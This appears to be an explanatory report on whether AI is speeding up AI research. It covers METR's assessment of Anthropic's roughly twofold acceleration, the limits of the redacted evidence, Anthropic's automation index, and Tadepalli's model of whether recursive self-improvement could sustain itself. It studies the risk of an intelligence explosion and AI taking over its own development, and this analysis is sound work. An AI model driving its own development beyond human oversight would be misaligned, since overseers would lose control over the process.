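A one-off doubling makes progress jump, then slow down again. If AI adds 10 per cent each time, the speed-up keeps rising, but every step still takes longer than the last. At 30 per cent, the steps get shorter and the process sustains itself. Even then, infinitely many steps would take 12/(1 − 1.2/1.3) = 156 months, or 13 years, so a self-sustaining process need not be fast. At step 2, its speed-up is also much smaller than the one-off doubling. Finding that research now goes twice as fast therefore does not show which kind of speed-up is under way.

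AI companies keep adding researchers and chips, so their progress can accelerate even if AI's contribution could not sustain the acceleration by itself. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, therefore defines a software-driven intelligence explosion as an acceleration that would continue with no growth in computing power or human staff. Nobody can observe this directly while companies are adding both.

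### METR's study of Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave METR free use of Anthropic's models, mostly to analyse data.

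Anthropic showed METR benchmark scores for unreleased models and records of how efficiently it trained and ran its models. METR also saw staff survey results and figures for computing power, headcount, code changes and spending on agents. It interviewed about 15 employees. Anthropic refused a few requests for data it considered too sensitive.

The main published measurement comes from Anthropic's version of the ECI, on which progress has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (interval 1.5 to 2.8). The company made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at the earlier pace. The data include three unreleased models that finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express.

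METR combined this with the rest of its evidence and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, but said it would not be surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

METR guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but it thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025. Progress has sped up for other reasons before. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models.

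If Anthropic's pace has doubled and AI supplies 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI the company would be going 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore makes its progress about 1.7 times (2/1.2) as fast as it would otherwise be, the figure the AI Futures Project used for its November forecasts. The same calculation gives 1.2 if the pace has risen 1.3-fold, and 2.1 if it has tripled.

AI provided most of this help by assisting people. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. Riemer and Peter were therefore right that people still take part in every round of development, but if they thought this would keep AI from speeding up the rounds, they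 were mistaken.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that would stop progress no matter how much AI helped. It found no evidence that a shortage of ideas, data or computing power would do so in the next 12 months. But METR isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic gave it more detailed information.

### How far to trust the estimate

The estimate of 1.9 depends on how METR analysed the scores. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR says this last figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier progress looked slower than it was, or because other companies tuned their models more closely to benchmarks. If Anthropic's true pace before October 2025 was a third higher than measured, its acceleration also falls to about 1.4.

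The tasks in Anthropic's index are easy to check, so gains on it could also overstate gains in the research judgment that would speed up the next round of AI development. METR's other evidence helps address this because it includes interviews about the research itself, but much of it depends on how employees judge their own work.

In informal polls and interviews, employees using Anthropic's most capable internal model estimated on average that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. A few months earlier, employees using Claude Mythos 5 had reported half that. METR considers such reports hard to interpret, and the developers in its first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed.

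In a survey from May 2026, METR (2026) asked people how much AI tools had changed their work. The median answer for speed was a factor of 3, but the medians for the value of the work were only 1.4 to 2. METR's staff gave lower answers for value than any other group it studied, possibly because they knew of the earlier trial. The same month, METR (2026) criticised the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report for its small sample, coarse questions and framing.

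Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains what an earlier claim of a fourfold productivity gain would mean. On one interpretation, Anthropic would be just as well off without any AI if every technical employee could instead do four hours of work, including meetings and thinking, in one. The post calls it very unlikely that AI was helping that much.

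A twelvefold gain for individuals could be consistent with a twofold gain for the company. If AI makes people 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of their work and doesn't help with the rest, they finish everything about twice as fast. Employees may also be counting work they would not have bothered to do without AI.

The most serious limitation is that outsiders can't see most of the evidence. METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR could say that evidence had been removed and whether its findings depended on it. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said that publishing what drives the speed-up would show competitors how to go faster.

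That is a reasonable concern, but the company was also about to sell shares to the public, so it had a financial interest in what people believed about its pace. METR's access makes its conclusion much more credible than a press release. But METR says much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and nobody outside the two organisations can judge whether METR chose the right one.

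### Anthropic's own figures

Until November, Anthropic gave lower estimates than METR did. In its August risk report, Anthropic said that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that a private version put the central estimate just below 2. In that version, Anthropic said the estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that a true factor above 2 was plausible. METR used figures from the private version to calculate 1.97 for one of the company's leading indicators. Anthropic had also become less confident because the models were saturating its most concrete tests, according to Benzinga (2026). In its September report on Claude Opus 5.5, the company estimated a speed-up factor of at least 1.5, as Mowshowitz notes.

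These figures are consistent with METR's. An estimate of at least 1.5 allows for 1.9, and none of the measurements is precise enough to distinguish 1.8 from 2. METR also had data on models that finished training after August.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy for "dramatically accelerated progress". The company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects overall progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

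METR instead compared progress on well-specified tasks with the average pace from March 2024 to October 2025. Anthropic could accept METR's figure and still be below its own threshold if it had sustained a faster pace at some earlier time, or if its models have improved less at other tasks. Early in November, Anthropic said in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had already crossed it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, though it agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low.

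Anthropic also publishes figures on how much of its work AI does. Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026, and a typical engineer was merging eight times as much code as in 2021 to 2025, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says the eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality.

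The R&D Automation Index, which Anthropic introduced in September, covers more than code. Tadepalli explains that the company sorted its work on models into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time spent on it and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic said that Claude led 26 per cent of the work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. If that 26 per cent took people no time, and they spread the time saved over the rest of the work, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74).

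Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated the index and projected that Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and might do nearly all of it by the end of that year. But the index has risen for only six months. Anthropic also used its own models to make the ratings and published only the totals, so outsiders can't tell whether the remaining tasks are harder to automate than those Claude already leads.

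Two tests in which AI models speed up training code show how quickly further gains can become harder to find. Anthropic regularly asks new models to speed up the same piece of training code. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. In METR's test on the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already found the easy gains, the best agent achieved an improvement of only about 1.5 per cent. A company with already highly optimised training code is in much the same position as the speedrun's contestants.

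### Whether the speed-up will compound

Mowshowitz reads METR's study as evidence that AI could take over its own development in 2027. He sees no clear bottleneck, and says a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. He points out that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for 2026. But he allows that the estimates could be wrong, that bottlenecks could appear, or that people could stop the companies.

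Cotra likewise writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. A simple calculation shows where such a date can come from. Anthropic has just made two years of ordinary progress in 12 months. Suppose that each further two years' worth multiplies the pace by g. The next two years' worth then takes 12/g months, the one after that 12/g² months, and so on. If g is greater than 1, the total is

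12/g + 12/g² + 12/g³ + … = 12/(g − 1) months.

If the pace doubles each time (g = 2), progress becomes infinite within the next 12 months. If the pace rises by half each time, that takes two years, and if it rises by a tenth, ten years. If g is 1, the pace stays at twice the old one and there is no runaway. METR's study shows that the pace has risen once, by an uncertain amount and partly for reasons other than AI, which is far too little information to estimate g.

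In September 2026, Tom Cunningham, Lukas Althoff, Basil Halperin and colleagues concluded more cautiously in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. Even if they are right, Mowshowitz could still be right about 2027, because the loops may strengthen as models improve. But his forecast requires the loops to become self-sustaining within about a year, even as AI research keeps getting harder.

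### How time horizons enter the calculation

Tadepalli uses METR's chart to estimate whether the loop of AI improving AI could sustain itself. He separates two ways better AI helps research. Capability is the share of research tasks AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power.

Neither greater efficiency nor the ability to take on new tasks helps for long without the other. If AI becomes more efficient but cannot take on new tasks, research still has to wait for people to do the rest. If AI can do every task but never becomes more efficient, the company has to spread the same number of AI researchers over more work.

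Tasks that still need humans can limit how much research a company does, even with unlimited AI labour. The table shows that limit relative to what the company's staff could do alone. "Fixed proportions" means that extra work on one task can't make up for too little work on another. "Partly replaceable" uses Tadepalli's main estimate of how much extra work on one task can make up for too little on another.

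| Share of tasks AI can do | Fixed proportions | Partly replaceable |
|---|---|---|
| 26% | 1.35 times | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 5.9 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 95% | 20 times | 2,200 times |

A few tasks that only people can do might therefore limit research severely or hardly at all, depending on how far other work can replace them. Nobody has measured this for AI research, and Tadepalli takes his value for it from a model of the wider economy.

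To estimate how quickly AI takes over tasks, he assumes that an AI can do every research task shorter than its time horizon and none that is longer. He then needs to know how research hours divide between short and long tasks. From the tasks that METR timed, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 per cent of the work still left to people. The return to capability is

r_C = k s g_h / ((1 − σ) g_R).

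Here g_h is the yearly growth rate of the time horizon, which is 1.93 for METR's doubling time of 131 days (ln 2 divided by 131/365). The share of that growth due to better software rather than more computing power is s = 0.46. The 60 per cent figure corresponds to k = 1.31, since 1 − 2^(−1.31) ≈ 0.6. The growth rate of research staff is g_R = 0.86, and σ = 0.61 measures how easily one task can substitute for another.

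The result is about 3.45. A value above 1 means that when total research effort doubles, the limit set by human tasks more than doubles, so those tasks don't stop the acceleration.

With the other values unchanged, r_C would be about 2.1 if the horizon doubled every seven months and 4.1 if it doubled every 3.6 months. It would fall below 1 only if doubling took longer than about 15 months. So whether the horizon doubles every three months or every four makes little difference to this question, though it matters more for forecasts that extend the chart to a chosen task length.

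The formula's assumptions are less secure than METR's trend. Tadepalli estimates k from only 15 tasks, the ones METR timed that took people more than four hours. When he includes tasks of more than an hour, k drops to 0.52 and each doubling automates only about 30 per cent of the remaining work, though r_C is still about 1.4. A bigger problem is that OpenAI's agents often need help with research tasks far shorter than METR's horizons, so AI probably takes over research more slowly than the formula implies.

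The estimate for efficiency is much closer to the limit. Tadepalli estimates that efficiency grows at a rate of 0.92 a year, and dividing that by the growth rate of research staff gives a return of 1.07. This means that doubling the total research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient, just above the factor of 2 needed to sustain the process.

The 0.92 is a weighted average of four estimates that differ by more than a factor of ten. The highest, 1.17, comes from the falling price of running openly available models that reach a fixed score on a science test. The lowest, 0.09, counts only improvements that help small and large models equally. The return would be 1.36 using only the highest estimate and about 0.1 using only the lowest.

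Tadepalli then drew all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges 200,000 times. AI research sustained its own acceleration in 49 per cent of the draws. He stresses that the data are too poor to treat this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. Efficiency was the tighter limit in 80 per cent of the draws. Knowing the true growth rate of efficiency would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing that of the time horizon would remove almost none. METR saw Anthropic's records of how efficiently it runs its models, which are the kind of evidence Tadepalli asks for.

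His model leaves out AI that chooses research directions better than any person, which could make an explosion more likely. It also leaves out the computing power that experiments need, which could prevent one. He cites two estimates by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu of how well researchers and computing power can replace each other. In the estimate that counts all research computing, they replace each other easily. In the one that counts only experiments on the scale of the largest models, they can't replace each other at all, so a million AI researchers would have to wait for the same chips as a thousand.

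Companies can loosen that limit by buying more chips. The combined revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* puts annualised growth in 2026 at eightfold. Better models bring in more money, which pays for the computing power to train the next ones. This loop could keep progress accelerating even if software alone could not, but only as fast as people can make chips and build data centres.
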